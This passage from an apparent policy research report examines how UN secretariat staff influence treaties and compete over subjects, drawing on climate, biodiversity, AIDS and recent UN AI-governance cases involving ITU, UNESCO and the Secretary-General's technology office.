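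This is the strongest claim of drafting power in any of these studies, and it comes from one anonymous official. Well and colleagues don't identify the section or compare the staff's draft with the adopted text. They also cite a study by Allan, Roger and Hale, which lists the secretariat among the actors who steered governments towards agreement, along with the French hosts, American and Chinese diplomats and a coalition of governments that wanted an ambitious deal.

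Staff also told Well and colleagues that they looked for "landing zones", the compromises that governments were most likely to accept. The staff may therefore have made an agreement easier to reach without changing its content much, which would still matter if the talks might otherwise have collapsed.

In early October 2015, weeks before the Paris conference, the two co-chairs of the climate talks issued a draft shortened to 20 pages. One of them, Ahmed Djoghlaf of Algeria, had headed the biodiversity secretariat and was highly experienced in assembling UN texts. At the next session, in Bonn, developing countries objected that the draft left out their demands, and governments put proposals back until it ran to more than 50 pages. Although the draft came from a trusted and experienced source, governments would not accept it without the proposals they cared about.

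The staff had less success when they tried to widen the subject of the climate talks. At the 2019 climate conference in Madrid, they hosted an event on how climate change might threaten social stability. They invited human rights officials and representatives of Ghana and Germany, which were promoting the link between climate and security at the UN. But governments decide what to negotiate, and according to Well and colleagues, security was still not on the formal agenda several years later.

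### The carbon-credit scheme

Staff gained much more control in one technical area of climate policy. The Clean Development Mechanism, set up under the Kyoto Protocol, let industrialised countries meet part of their emissions targets by buying credits from projects in developing countries. A wind farm in India, for example, could earn credits for the emissions it prevented. Working out the credits meant calculating how much local power plants would have emitted without the wind farm, using a method called a baseline methodology.

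These formulas were worth a lot of money to project owners. Suppose a wind farm produces 100,000 megawatt-hours a year. If the approved formula counts 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide avoided for each megawatt-hour of other power the farm replaces, the owner earns 90,000 credits a year, but at 0.6 tonnes the owner earns only 60,000. At the early 2011 price of about €12 a credit, the difference is about €360,000 a year.

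Project developers originally proposed the formulas. Independent reviewers then assessed them for the Methodologies Panel, a group of experts that advised the scheme's executive board. The board, whose members came from national governments, decided whether to approve each formula. *More Resources* (Michaelowa and Michaelowa, 2024) uses the board's decisions to trace what happened next.

In June 2007 the board let secretariat staff first assess each proposal and draft the recommendation. From February 2010 staff could skip the independent reviewers if two panel members of their choice supported them. From November 2010 they could start revising existing formulas without a request. By the end of 2012 they could officially propose new formulas, and they were the only people who took part in every quality check. The board kept the final decision throughout.

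Michaelowa and Michaelowa attribute this change to revenue that governments had not planned for. The secretariat charged fees for registering projects and issuing credits, and demand was much higher than expected. The fees brought in over $350 million within a decade, and in 2012 they exceeded the secretariat's entire budget. Its staff posts rose from 34 in 1995 to 558.5 in 2015, and much of the growth after 2007 was in the carbon-credit department. With more experts, the secretariat could offer to do the panel's work faster and better, and board members with other jobs had good reason to agree.

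But the boom brought in more projects as well as more money. The board said it gave staff a larger role because the panel could not keep up, which would have been a sensible reason even if staff had not sought that role. Michaelowa and Michaelowa also looked at a smaller sister scheme run by the same secretariat, where fee income never grew much and staff were much less active in proposing new duties. That scheme had few projects too, though, so the comparison doesn't show whether money or workload made the difference.

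The best evidence against the workload explanation comes from the years after the market collapsed. The price of a credit fell from €12 in early 2011 to €0.40 in early 2013, and few new projects arrived. Staff then wrote more rules. They calculated standard firewood-use figures for 34 countries, mostly for projects that distribute efficient stoves, but only 41 projects ever used one. They also opened a loan scheme for developers, which paid out $3.7 million in 63 loans. The secretariat later expected to write off more than 20 of them completely. Michaelowa and Michaelowa conclude that managers were hoping the market would recover and finding work for staff in the meantime. They had reached a similar view of the boom years in a 2017 statistical study.

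In November 2012 the Methodologies Panel, a group of the scheme's own experts, formally criticised some of the staff's work. It objected to guidelines for standardised formulas, which the staff had developed and the board had approved in late 2011, and to contested numerical values that the staff had put into a document called a work programme. According to Michaelowa and Michaelowa, no official committee under the climate convention had questioned the quality of the secretariat's work before. But a national delegate they interviewed called the cases where staff input had done harm "infinitesimal" next to the benefits.

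Michaelowa and Michaelowa think that the climate secretariat's staff probably made new formulas more lenient when they took over from independent reviewers, and existing formulas stricter when they took over revisions from developers. A secretariat that gains control over technical rules on AI might therefore strengthen or weaken them, depending partly on whose work it replaces. An international body that charged companies for testing or certifying AI systems would, like the climate secretariat, have income that depended on the industry rather than on governments' yearly decisions.

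Staff also moved the resources to a new purpose, although the money was legally reserved for the credit scheme. Between 2013 and 2015 they opened five regional centres, in Togo, Uganda, Grenada, Colombia and Thailand, to help developers find projects. When projects became scarce, the centres began helping governments with their national plans under the Paris Agreement. Governments had little reason to object to free help, but they had not originally asked for it from this fund.

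This freedom did not last. The secretariat cut posts heavily from late 2015, and by March 2024 it had a budget shortfall of €78 million while the number of items on the conference agenda kept growing, according to the Daily Maverick (2024), a South African news outlet. Biermann also reports that the secretariat of the UN-backed scientific platform on biodiversity received 77 per cent of its income from four countries. Governments can limit a secretariat's work by withholding money, even if they can't easily control everything its staff write.

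### Cities, companies and the search for attention

The climate secretariat became bolder after the 2009 Copenhagen conference failed to produce a new treaty. In Biermann's reading, governments had lost their collective leadership and let staff go beyond the tight limits on their role. Christiana Figueres of Costa Rica, who headed the secretariat from 2010 to 2016, used speeches, social media and a meeting with the Pope to promote climate action. Staff could not tell governments to cut emissions, but they could encourage others to put pressure on them.

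Political scientists use the term orchestration for cases where an organisation that can't command its target, here national governments, works through intermediaries such as cities, companies and campaign groups. Hickmann, Widerberg and colleagues (2021) used this idea to argue that the climate secretariat had gradually expanded its role. In a later chapter, *The Evolution of International Environmental Bureaucracies*, Hickmann and colleagues (2024) examined three initiatives, using documents and seventeen interviews with secretariat staff and people from local authorities and non-governmental organisations.

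The staff started the first initiative, Momentum for Change, in 2011 to publicise successful climate projects and give them awards. The core budget could not pay for it because it lay outside the secretariat's mandate. Figueres's team raised money from the Gates and Rockefeller foundations, the World Economic Forum and others, so governments had no formal grounds to object. Governments eventually welcomed the initiative, which surprised some of the people involved. By late 2016 four staff members were working on it.

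Governments played a much larger part in the other two initiatives. Peru and France, which hosted the 2014 and 2015 climate conferences, launched the Lima–Paris Action Agenda with the secretariat and the UN Secretary-General's office to collect promises from cities, companies and other groups before the Paris conference. The secretariat played only a small part in starting it. Peru also launched an online register of such promises with the secretariat's support. By 2017 the register held 12,549 commitments, including 2,508 from cities and 2,138 from companies.

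That number is weak evidence of the staff's influence, because the register drew on existing databases and many of the promises would have existed without it. For orchestration to work, the promises would also have had to make governments more willing to accept an ambitious agreement. Hickmann and colleagues make a strong case that staff found a new way to operate, but they doubt whether it had a discernible impact on climate politics. Governments had other reasons to be more willing in 2015 than in 2009, including the joint announcement of climate targets by the United States and China in November 2014.

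Saerbeck, Well and colleagues (2020), in *Brokering Climate Action*, surveyed organisations active in climate policy between September 2015 and March 2016, asking one person in each about its contacts. They then conducted 33 interviews with government delegates, outside groups and secretariat staff. They concluded that the climate secretariat "may gradually be moving" from a neutral role towards an influential one, and that it was building links with actors outside the negotiations to do so. The survey is weak evidence of influence because its respondents came from attendance lists for climate conferences, which the secretariat itself organises. Well and colleagues also report that conference participants surveyed in 2015 and 2016 said they trusted the climate and biodiversity staff on policy as well as procedure.

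Researchers disagree about how staff gain influence. Depledge thought any influence the climate staff had depended on staying invisible. Well and colleagues argue that delegates already have more information than they can use, so staff have to compete openly for their attention. Both may be right about different tasks. The officials who claim to have written part of the Paris text did it quietly, while Figueres's campaign could only work if people noticed it. Staff who want governments to take catastrophic AI risk seriously might need to campaign, but that could make governments less willing to trust other staff with drafting.

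### Biodiversity as a climate subject

The biodiversity staff in Montreal had more freedom to act than the climate staff from the start. Their treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity, gives them the job of coordinating with other international bodies. They may organise workshops for a single country, which the climate staff may not. Siebenhüner called them a "lean shark in troubled waters" in *The Biodiversity Secretariat*, his chapter for the comparison of nine bureaucracies. Saerbeck and colleagues cite his work among studies showing that secretariats with small staffs and narrow mandates have still influenced how others understand a problem.

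Well and colleagues heard that when a few governments showed interest in ocean acidification and seabed mining, biodiversity secretariat officials tried to "make it an issue" for the rest. They found experts, held workshops and helped delegates connect these subjects with debates at home. They hoped the governments' conference would then recognise the subjects as important and ask the secretariat to do more.

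The same thing happened with business. From 2005 the staff held events for companies, building on some governments' interest. In 2010 the conference asked them to set up a forum where governments and companies could meet, and the staff launched a partnership to provide it. The conference later asked for more work of this kind, and the European Union paid for it. Some governments were interested before the staff acted, but it is doubtful that this interest would have led to a permanent programme without them.

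Sikina Jinnah studied a more ambitious effort by the biodiversity secretariat. In the 2000s climate change received far more political attention than the loss of species and habitats, and delegates usually saw the connection between them only as a warmer climate threatening nature. The secretariat's staff promoted the opposite connection, that healthy forests, wetlands and coasts help people cope with climate change. In *Post-Treaty Politics* (2014), Jinnah called this "an aggressive marketing campaign". In *Marketing Linkages* (2011), she argued that the secretariat influenced how governments managed the overlap between the two subjects. She gave much of the credit to its entrepreneurial head at the time, Djoghlaf, who later co-chaired the Paris talks.

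Climate negotiators took up parts of the idea. In 2010 they agreed that payments for protecting forests must be consistent with conserving biological diversity. The 2021 climate conference recognised "the interlinked global crises of climate change and biodiversity loss". But many conservation groups and governments with large forests were saying the same thing, and ecologists had said it for years. Secretariat staff probably helped spread the idea among diplomats, though nobody has shown that the climate texts would have been different without the staff's efforts.

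The link is also still weak organisationally. The heads of the climate, biodiversity and desertification secretariats have met since 2001 in a Joint Liaison Group to coordinate their work. In a legal briefing in June 2025, Greenpeace (2025) was still asking governments to give the group a mandate, because it relied on coordination among secretariats. After more than two decades of meetings, the secretariats still could not make governments negotiate jointly on the overlap between the treaties.

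The desertification secretariat shows that staff can also keep an existing idea in circulation. Biermann reports that the term "desertification" would have been less prominent if the secretariat's staff had not kept using and defending it. Bauer's *Does Bureaucracy Really Matter?* (2006) compares the desertification and ozone secretariats and treats both as having an authority of their own. However, governments had put the word in the title of the 1994 treaty, and African governments had campaigned for that treaty, so the staff were defending a subject that some of their members badly wanted to keep.

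### When staff influence is likely

*Post-Treaty Politics* gives the clearest general explanation of why staff sometimes matter. Jinnah compared the biodiversity case with two from the World Trade Organization and one in which the secretariat of the treaty on trade in endangered species tried and failed to influence an outcome. The failed case partly answers Moravcsik's complaint that scholars choose cases in which officials succeeded.

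She proposes that staff are more likely to have influence when governments' preferences are not yet settled, because staff can still shape them. They are also more likely to have influence when nobody else could easily do their work. If a government, a campaign group or another organisation can supply the same knowledge or contacts, delegates lose little by ignoring the secretariat.

The other cases fit this fairly well. Governments had firm views on who should cut emissions, so Busch found little influence there, but few had a view on the formula for a stove project in Togo. The ozone staff knew the amended protocol better than almost anyone. Paris fits less well because governments' positions were firm. But they lacked a drafter they all trusted, and the staff could take on that role without having much say over the goals.

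Jinnah's second condition, that staff are hard to replace, may sometimes be a result of staff influence as well as a cause of it. In the carbon-credit scheme, independent reviewers could assess formulas well until the rules allowed staff to bypass them. Staff became hard to replace partly because they had helped to remove that alternative.

For catastrophic AI risk, one of the two conditions favours staff influence and the other does not. Many governments have not decided what they think about loss of control of AI systems, which leaves room for staff to shape their views. But companies, universities and national institutes hold most of the technical knowledge, so delegates can learn more about the danger from them than from a UN office. UN staff are harder to replace as organisers and drafters, and in those roles they could affect how much time the subject gets.

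Much of the evidence on drafting and persuasion comes from secretariat staff. All 21 of Well and colleagues' reported interviews were with secretariat officials, and Bauer relied largely on his interviews in Nairobi, although he also attended a meeting of the treaty's members. Michaelowa and Michaelowa had the most independent evidence, which came from the board's published decisions and the secretariat's accounts. The table lists the conditions that raised or lowered the secretariats' influence in these studies and the evidence for each.

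| Condition | Effect on staff influence | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' positions are unsettled | Raises it | Biodiversity as protection against climate change | Jinnah's case studies; no proof that climate texts would have differed |
| Stakes are high and positions are firm | Lowers it | Emission cuts in the 1990s | Busch's case study |
| Staff know the rules better than delegates | Raises it | Reporting under the amended ozone treaty | Mainly interviews with staff, by Bauer |
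| The subject is technical and attracts little notice | Raises it | Formulas for carbon credits | Board decisions, plus interviews that included a national delegate, by Michaelowa and Michaelowa |
| Income comes from outside governments | Probably raises it | Carbon-credit fees | Secretariat accounts; workload grew at the same time |
| Governments want a deal but distrust each other's drafts | Raises it, mostly over wording | Part of the Paris Agreement | One staff member's account, reported by Well and colleagues, and a separate study naming several other actors |
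| Governments allow staff to work with other bodies and single countries | Raises it | Oceans and business under the biodiversity treaty | Treaty text and conference decisions; interviews with staff for how the issues arose |
| Staff can recruit cities and companies as allies | Unclear | Awards and registers before Paris | Interviews with staff and outside groups, by Hickmann and colleagues; effect on governments not shown |
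| A few governments supply most of the money | Lowers it | Biodiversity science platform | Funding shares reported by Biermann; no case of donors changing a report |

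## Why do international organisations compete, and what happens to the subject they compete for?

The climate staff and the biodiversity staff each served their own treaty. When a new subject has no treaty, staff in several organisations can claim it at once, and they then put some of their effort into defending those claims against each other.

### How one subject gets several claimants

Governments wrote the founding treaties of most UN agencies in broad terms so that the agencies could take up unforeseen problems. The constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO), for example, defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being. When AIDS spread in the 1980s, WHO could claim it as a disease. UNICEF, the children's agency, could claim it because mothers were passing the virus to their babies, UNESCO because schools could teach prevention, and the World Bank because the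 epidemic was making its borrowers poorer. All these claims were reasonable, and no official had the power to choose between them.

Governments often respond by creating a coordinator, but they rarely give it much power. When they set up the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) in 1972, about 200 environmental agreements already existed. UNEP was supposed to coordinate this work but had no authority to direct the other bodies, as Biermann, van Driel and colleagues report in *Governance Fragmentation*.

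When several organisations claim the same subject, voluntary contributions lead them to compete for donors' money. Suppose a donor offers $10 million for work on a new subject, and a credible bid, with a pilot project and a few specialists, costs $1 million. If three bodies bid and have equal chances, each spends $1 million for an expected return of $3.3 million. A ninth body would still gain by bidding, since it could expect $1.1 million. But nine bidders would together spend $9 million to win $10 million, even if they all sincerely cared about the subject. Real contests are less wasteful, since donors usually have a favourite and a losing body's pilot project may still do some good.

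The heads of specialised agencies also have to win elections, and a visible project gives them something to show for their term. Lee Jong-wook took office as WHO's director-general in July 2003. By December, WHO had launched a plan to have three million people in poorer countries on AIDS drugs by the end of 2005. The number taking them rose from roughly 400,000 to about 1.3 million by that deadline. It is hard to prove that elections produce such projects. Heads appointed by the Secretary-General launch them too, and Lee had an obvious reason to act because people were dying for lack of drugs.

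Governments encourage the competition by taking an issue to whichever body suits them, which political scientists call forum shopping. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes how rich countries resisted efforts by the UN's trade and development conference to deal with patents and copyright. Over the protests of developing countries, the rich countries pushed the subject towards the World Intellectual Property Organization and then the World Trade Organization.

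Some scholars think governments create the overlap on purpose. A review by Biermann, van Driel and colleagues quotes Maria Ivanova and Jennifer Roy, who argue that governments "deliberately create weak and underfunded international organizations" because they fear for their sovereignty. The review also cites Radoslav Dimitrov, who calls some forest institutions "decoys" that let governments seem to act. If this is right, staff compete over responsibilities that governments divided badly. The review started from 242 articles on fragmentation, meaning the spread of a subject across many institutions, and found that most of the literature examines the consequences of fragmentation and little of it examines the causes.

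### Where competition might lead

Organisational ecology, a branch of sociology, studies organisations roughly as biologists study species. Its founders counted breweries, newspapers, labour unions and other organisations over periods of 100 to 300 years. When a new kind of organisation appeared, its numbers rose quickly, then levelled off and often fell. Each kind has a niche, the mix of money, authority and members it needs, and competition increases as the niche fills.

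Abbott, Green and Keohane (2013), in *Organizational Ecology in World Politics*, applied this to international organisations. They assumed that staff care most about their organisation's survival, although they also care about its official purpose. Intergovernmental organisations get their authority from states, so they can try to dominate a subject and protect their "turf". Private bodies can't exclude anyone, so they tend to look for an empty niche. By their calculation, the number of non-governmental organisations had grown by nearly 10 per cent a year since 1990, against 3 per cent for intergovernmental ones. They later published the argument as *Organizational Ecology and Institutional Change in Global Governance* (2016).

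This theory predicts that UN bodies with overlapping mandates will keep competing, and that a weak body in a crowded field will suffer most if it cannot move to another. The evidence is mainly illustrative examples from climate policy. *How Did Environmental Governance Become Complex?* objects that such work overlooks mutualism, in which organisations help each other to grow, as campaign groups and international organisations have done on the environment.

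A more hopeful theory holds that competing bodies gradually settle into a division of labour that nobody designed. The same governments belong to most of these bodies and lose if one body's rules contradict another's, so they adjust what they ask of each. Supporters of the theory point to trade in genetically modified crops and to patents on medicines, where the organisations ended up with distinct roles even though governments disagreed sharply. Both cases involve binding rules, and governments have to act when such rules contradict each other. They don't have to act when two training programmes overlap, so bodies that mostly run projects and give advice may overlap for much longer.

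Whether fragmentation does harm may depend on its type. *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures* (Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes three types. Fragmentation is synergistic when nearly all countries belong to one core institution and the others fit closely around it, as with the ozone treaties. It is cooperative when the institutions are loosely linked but their core rules don't conflict. It is conflictive when unrelated institutions have clashing rules and different powerful backers. This is the case for plant genetic material, where the biodiversity treaty affirms each state's rights over its own resources and a trade agreement strengthens patents. Biermann and colleagues find that fragmentation can make small deals quicker to negotiate, but that countries left out may never join.

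*The NGO Scramble* (Alexander Cooley and James Ron, 2002) concludes that insecure funding can make well-meaning organisations hide problems and put contract renewal before results. One of its cases is the refugee camps around Goma, in what was then Zaire, after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Militias who had taken part in the killing controlled many of the camps and diverted aid. Aid groups worked there on short, renewable contracts, so a group that protested or left could expect a competitor to replace it. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left, but many groups stayed. The paper mostly covers charities and contractors, but a UN office that depends on short grants faces a similar choice between reporting problems and protecting its funding.

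### AIDS: from one programme to many and back

WHO set up a small AIDS programme in 1986 under Jonathan Mann, an American epidemiologist. Donors gave generously, and within a few years the programme, later named the Global Programme on AIDS, was one of the largest WHO had ever run. In October 1987 the UN General Assembly confirmed that WHO should lead the UN's work on the disease.

Other organisations had their own boards and donors, and by the early 1990s UNICEF, UNESCO, the UN Development Programme, the UN Population Fund and the World Bank all had AIDS projects alongside WHO's. There was conflict inside WHO too. Jonathan Mann, who led its AIDS programme, treated AIDS as a problem of discrimination as well as infection, and the director-general who appointed him had given him a free hand. The next director-general, Hiroshi Nakajima, wanted closer control, and Mann resigned in 1990.

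Donors were now paying several organisations to do similar things, and ministries in poor countries had to deal with each separately. An outside review in 1992 called for better coordination. In 1993 WHO's member states asked for a study of a joint programme, and in July 1994 the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), a group of 54 governments, approved one. The Joint United Nations Programme on HIV/AIDS (UNAIDS) opened in January 1996, with WHO, UNICEF, UNESCO, the UN Development Programme, the UN Population Fund and the World Bank as cosponsors.

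Many of the agencies' officials had resisted the plan for UNAIDS, so its adoption is good evidence that governments can override them when enough donors agree. But the cosponsoring agencies kept their own AIDS staff, budgets and boards, while the UNAIDS secretariat coordinated and campaigned.

Independent evaluations in 2002 and 2009 credited UNAIDS with raising political attention to AIDS but found it weaker at coordinating work within countries. Its board could instruct the secretariat but not the cosponsoring agencies. It is hard to tell how much of the attention was due to UNAIDS, because activists were also campaigning, the epidemic was getting worse and effective drugs had become available. UNAIDS estimated that spending on AIDS in poorer countries rose from about $300 million in 1996 to about $10 billion in 2007. Much of the increase came through the Global Fund and an American programme,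 which governments had set up outside UNAIDS.

The UNAIDS cosponsors did divide the work among themselves, as the hopeful theory predicts, but slowly and under pressure. They did not agree which of them would lead on each kind of help to countries until 2005, nine years after UNAIDS opened and after donors had complained again. The arrangement also depended on money. When donations fell in the mid-2010s, UNAIDS roughly halved the funding it passed to cosponsors, and several of them cut AIDS posts.

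A much larger cut came in 2025, when donors reduced their funding and the secretariat began to shed over half its staff. That September, Guterres published a reform plan that included the sentence "We plan to sunset UNAIDS by the end of 2026." Neither the programme's board nor its donors had expected this, according to Health Policy Watch's *With Future of UNAIDS in Question*. In December the board set up a working group, as reported in Devex's *UNAIDS board launches new process for transition amid sunset calls* (2025). It also divided the cosponsors, by then eleven, into six leads, including WHO and UNICEF, and five affiliates, including UNESCO and the World Bank, according to UNAIDS's *Terms Of Reference PCB Working Group on the further transition and integration* (2026). In an April status sheet, the UN (2026) still listed closure as the objective.

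On 26 October 2026 the UNAIDS board unanimously rejected closing the programme, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). *UNAIDS Board Rejects 'Sunsetting', Opting Instead For Transformation* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that UNAIDS will become a smaller "hub" with four functions: leadership and advocacy, coordination, data and targets, and support for community groups. The cosponsors will take over the technical work. The secretariat had already shrunk from 608 staff to 294, with 19 left at its Geneva headquarters. The board's decision then goes to ECOSOC, which created the programme and was due to decide in November under the UN's April timetable.

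This case fits Abbott and colleagues' assumption about survival well, since the organisation avoided closure even after losing half its staff. But its staff could not have managed that alone. Governments on the board, including donors, voted to keep it open, and the executive director thanked the countries and activists who had campaigned for it. The governments may simply have thought the work worth keeping. The UN's most senior official made the losing proposal, which suggests that rank counts for little against a united board.

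Governments can reduce overlap when they choose to. *Ordering global governance complexes*, a study of civil aviation, examines how states have dissolved or merged organisations and rewritten their mandates. Governments reduced overlap on AIDS only after years of complaints from donors. UNAIDS still calls itself the UN's only joint programme in its *Performance monitoring report*, so governments seem not to have set up another in three decades.

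### Climate: why the General Assembly took over the talks

UNEP seemed the obvious body to organise negotiations on a climate treaty. Its staff had run the ozone negotiations and pressed for the climate science panel, which UNEP sponsored jointly with the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). In December 1989 the General Assembly supported a request that the heads of UNEP and WMO begin preparing for talks.

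A year later governments changed their minds, and on 21 December 1990 the Assembly put the negotiations under its own authority, with UNEP and WMO in a supporting role. The Secretary-General chose Michael Zammit Cutajar, a Maltese official from the UN's trade and development conference, to head the small secretariat. The talks opened near Washington in February 1991 and produced the climate convention in May 1992.

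In an early commentary on the convention, the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky traced the move mainly to developing countries. They saw climate change as a question of development and money as well as environmental science. Few of their experts took part in the science panel, whose three working groups had British, Soviet and American chairs. In the General Assembly each of them would have a vote, and their diplomats already worked together as a bloc. Cihon and colleagues note that the United States has led most successful forum shopping, but in this case weaker states did so.

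The staff who had done most to put climate change on the agenda lost responsibility for the negotiations, and there is little sign that they could have prevented it. This fits the view that governments decide. It also fits the division-of-labour theory, because UNEP and WMO kept the scientific panel while a new secretariat served the talks. That division has lasted over thirty years.

Changing the host of the climate negotiations may have mattered less than it seems. UNEP kept the biodiversity negotiations, which ran at almost the same time and also finished in May 1992. Both treaties promise new money for developing countries and recognise that rich countries should do more. If the same bloc won similar terms in both negotiations, its size probably explains more than the choice of host. The move did affect the staff, since the climate secretariat, unlike the biodiversity one, is not part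 of UNEP.

Governments continued to choose the forums that suited them. Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues cite the Asia-Pacific Partnership of 2005 and the Major Economies Process of 2007, which the United States backed while rejecting the Kyoto Protocol. During the 2007 climate conference, the European Union threatened to boycott the next Major Economies meeting unless the UN talks produced a result. Biermann and colleagues still judged climate policy to be cooperative overall, with some conflict at the margins.

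### What rivalry does to the subject

Organisations compete for subjects that already attract money and attention. AIDS and climate change both became more prominent while UN bodies were competing over them, but the prominence probably attracted the competitors rather than resulting from the competition. Organisations may not compete at all over a danger if no donor will fund work on it. This makes the effects of rivalry itself hard to measure, but the two cases give some support to five of them.

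Of the effects of this competition, duplication has the strongest evidence. Donors complained about overlapping AIDS projects for years and then paid for a new organisation to address the overlap, which strongly suggests the problem was real. Cihon and colleagues add that separate environmental secretariats repeat one another's work and that poorer countries struggle to attend all the meetings. Duplication can still be worthwhile, and the complaints about AIDS projects came largely from the governments funding them.

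Competing organisations may also dilute a subject by treating it as more of the work they already do. On AIDS, UNESCO worked on schools and the World Bank made loans. But the epidemic needed teachers and money as well as doctors, so it is hard to say how much of this breadth was dilution. Climate policy also grew broader, and the conferences of 2007 and 2008 split dozens of agenda items among more than thirty negotiating groups. Because governments had put those items on the agenda, this is weak evidence about rivalry between organisations.

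The parts of a subject that bring nobody money or credit may be neglected. The clearest example is the ozone treaty, which from 1987 encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. The ozone staff and delegates were succeeding at their own task, and the damage fell under the climate treaty. Governments agreed to phase the gases down only in 2016. Cihon and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a central authority over environmental treaties. Others blame a lack of good substitutes, which would have slowed a single organisation too.

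The evidence from AIDS is weaker. The UNAIDS board chose to keep four functions in the hub, including data and support for community groups, which suggests that members feared no cosponsor would look after these. That shows what governments expected, not what would have happened. If they were right, a subject like loss of control of AI systems is in less danger from UN bodies fighting over it than from each preferring the parts of AI on which it already has projects.

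Overlap also provides spare capacity. When Mann's resignation disrupted WHO's programme, the other agencies' AIDS projects continued. When UNAIDS lost half its staff, eleven cosponsors with a presence in more than 130 countries were available to take over technical work. Cihon and colleagues argue that a single institution can fail all at once, while a group of institutions fails only if every member does. These cases are good evidence that spare capacity existed, but it is unknown whether it will be enough, because the cosponsors face the same shortage of donations.

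Competition might push organisations to perform better, but the evidence for this is thin. WHO launched its 2003 AIDS treatment plan after it had lost the leadership of AIDS work and while the new Global Fund was drawing donors' attention, so rivalry may have prompted it. The number of people on treatment more than tripled in two years, although cheaper drugs and the new money probably contributed more to this than the plan did. Cooley and Ron's work suggests that competition can make performance worse when contracts are short and donors can't easily check results. An organisation that must win next year's grant gains most from results that donors can count, such as people treated or trained, and has less reason to work on a danger that has not yet caused any harm.

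## How have UN bodies competed over AI?

ITU began working on AI before its members had passed any general resolution on it. In June 2017 it held the first AI for Good summit in Geneva, with other UN bodies and the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs technology competitions. ITU says in *International Telecommunication Union’s Contribution to the priority theme*, written for a UN commission on science and technology, that it has had a leading role since that year and aims to find practical uses of AI for global problems.

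ITU's highest authority is its plenipotentiary conference, where all member states meet every four years. At the 2018 conference in Dubai, governments tried to write a resolution on AI. *Proposals for new Resolution on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), ITU's log of the draft, lists twelve versions in twelve days. Governments could not agree, and the summits continued without a resolution.

They succeeded four years later in Bucharest. ITU's *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), known as resolution 214, tells staff to work on AI that makes networks more efficient and on networks that can support AI. It does not cover governing AI or making it safe. It also tells staff to keep working with other UN agencies through AI for Good, which by then had more than 40 UN partners.

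Johnson described a similar sequence in the history of the climate panel, where staff acted first and governments then had to decide how to respond. But governments wrote the ITU resolution themselves. Canada and the United States wrote one draft, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), European governments wrote another, and the adopted text combined the two. So staff influenced whether ITU would work on AI at all, and governments decided how narrowly to describe that work.

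At UNESCO, the staff's main project followed a request from members, who asked in 2019 for a text on AI ethics. A group of 24 experts chosen by the director-general drafted it in 2020, and governments negotiated and adopted it as a non-binding recommendation in November 2021. The United States, home to the largest AI companies, was not among them because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018. During the drafting, senior officials set up the Inter-Agency Working Group and put ITU and UNESCO jointly in charge.

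Meanwhile Guterres was building up a third centre in New York. In 2018 he appointed a panel on digital cooperation, which led to the post of technology envoy. Amandeep Singh Gill, who had helped run the panel's staff, took the post in 2022. In October 2023 Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI. Gill was one of its 39 members, and his office supplied its staff.

The Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), recommended a small AI office in the UN Secretariat that would report to and advise the Secretary-General, serve a new scientific panel and policy dialogue, and coordinate the UN's work on AI. Gill's office was the obvious starting point for it, so officials appear to have helped recommend their own expansion. However, the Advisory Body did not recommend a new international agency with powers to monitor and enforce rules, though such an agency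 might have become a rival to Gill's office.

Instead of creating the AI office, governments used the Global Digital Compact, adopted the same month, to ask Guterres to propose an office for digital matters in general. It was to use the envoy's existing resources, and he was to submit its functions, location and staffing for their approval. The office became ODET in January 2025, and it had no more authority over ITU or UNESCO than Guterres did.

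### New York against Geneva and Paris

ITU and UNESCO already had an arrangement for digital policy from the World Summit on the Information Society. The summit, with ITU as lead organiser, met in 2003 and 2005 and divided follow-up work among UN agencies. It also led to the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly meeting open to governments, companies and campaigners. Governments were due to review these arrangements in December 2025, less than a year after ODET opened. Governments now had two sets of commitments on digital policy, one associated mainly with UN bodies in Geneva and Paris and the other with those in New York.

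In a June 2025 blog post, the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, called this a struggle for "influence, resources, and relevance". Citing long-time observers, it reported that ODET saw the older process as competition, though ODET did not say so publicly. The Geneva and Paris agencies feared losing control of digital issues to New York. ITU, UNESCO and the UN commission that oversees the older process had therefore drawn closer together and lobbied governments to insist on integrating the two processes.

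Merging the two processes could favour either ODET or the agencies. If the older process merged into the Compact, both would be carried out mainly through the Compact, with ODET at the centre. If the Compact merged into the older process, the agencies would keep their forums and gain the Compact's tasks. The Internet Governance Project thought it more likely that both would continue in parallel because of bureaucratic inertia.

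In the December 2025 review, governments kept the older process and made the Internet Governance Forum permanent, and the Compact continued. They also gave AI work to the Inter-Agency Working Group, which ITU and UNESCO lead. According to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), the review resolution calls on the group to map the UN's AI training programmes, and provides for AI fellowships and research programmes. The agencies therefore did fairly well, but developing countries wanted training and fellowships whichever UN body arranged them.

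### How good is the evidence of rivalry?

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published in June 2026 by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Tony Oweke gives the most direct account of this competition. He had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He writes that UN bodies' digital and AI mandates often clash, and that shrinking donations give the bodies an incentive to compete. He says they fight over mandates, lobby governments to take positions that would strengthen them at other bodies' expense, and give advice based on self-serving readings of the rules.

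Procedural advice matters most for staff influence because small missions depend on it. Suppose a delegate wants a new UN task on dangerous AI capabilities and asks an official how to get it. The official could truthfully reply that a new task requires a cost estimate, which may delay the vote, while an existing programme could take on the work at once. If the official's own organisation runs that programme, the advice is correct but self-serving, and the delegate may never hear about a third option.

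Oweke was in a position to see this behaviour, and he put his name to the account. But he doesn't say which bodies did what, or cite a document or date, so readers can't check particular episodes. His bloc also had its own interests, since it had wanted a closer link between governments and the Panel than richer countries would accept. The Internet Governance Project's account is weaker because it relies on unnamed observers, but it agrees with his on lobbying. That agreement is some evidence, but people who follow UN digital policy talk to each other, so the two accounts may partly share sources.

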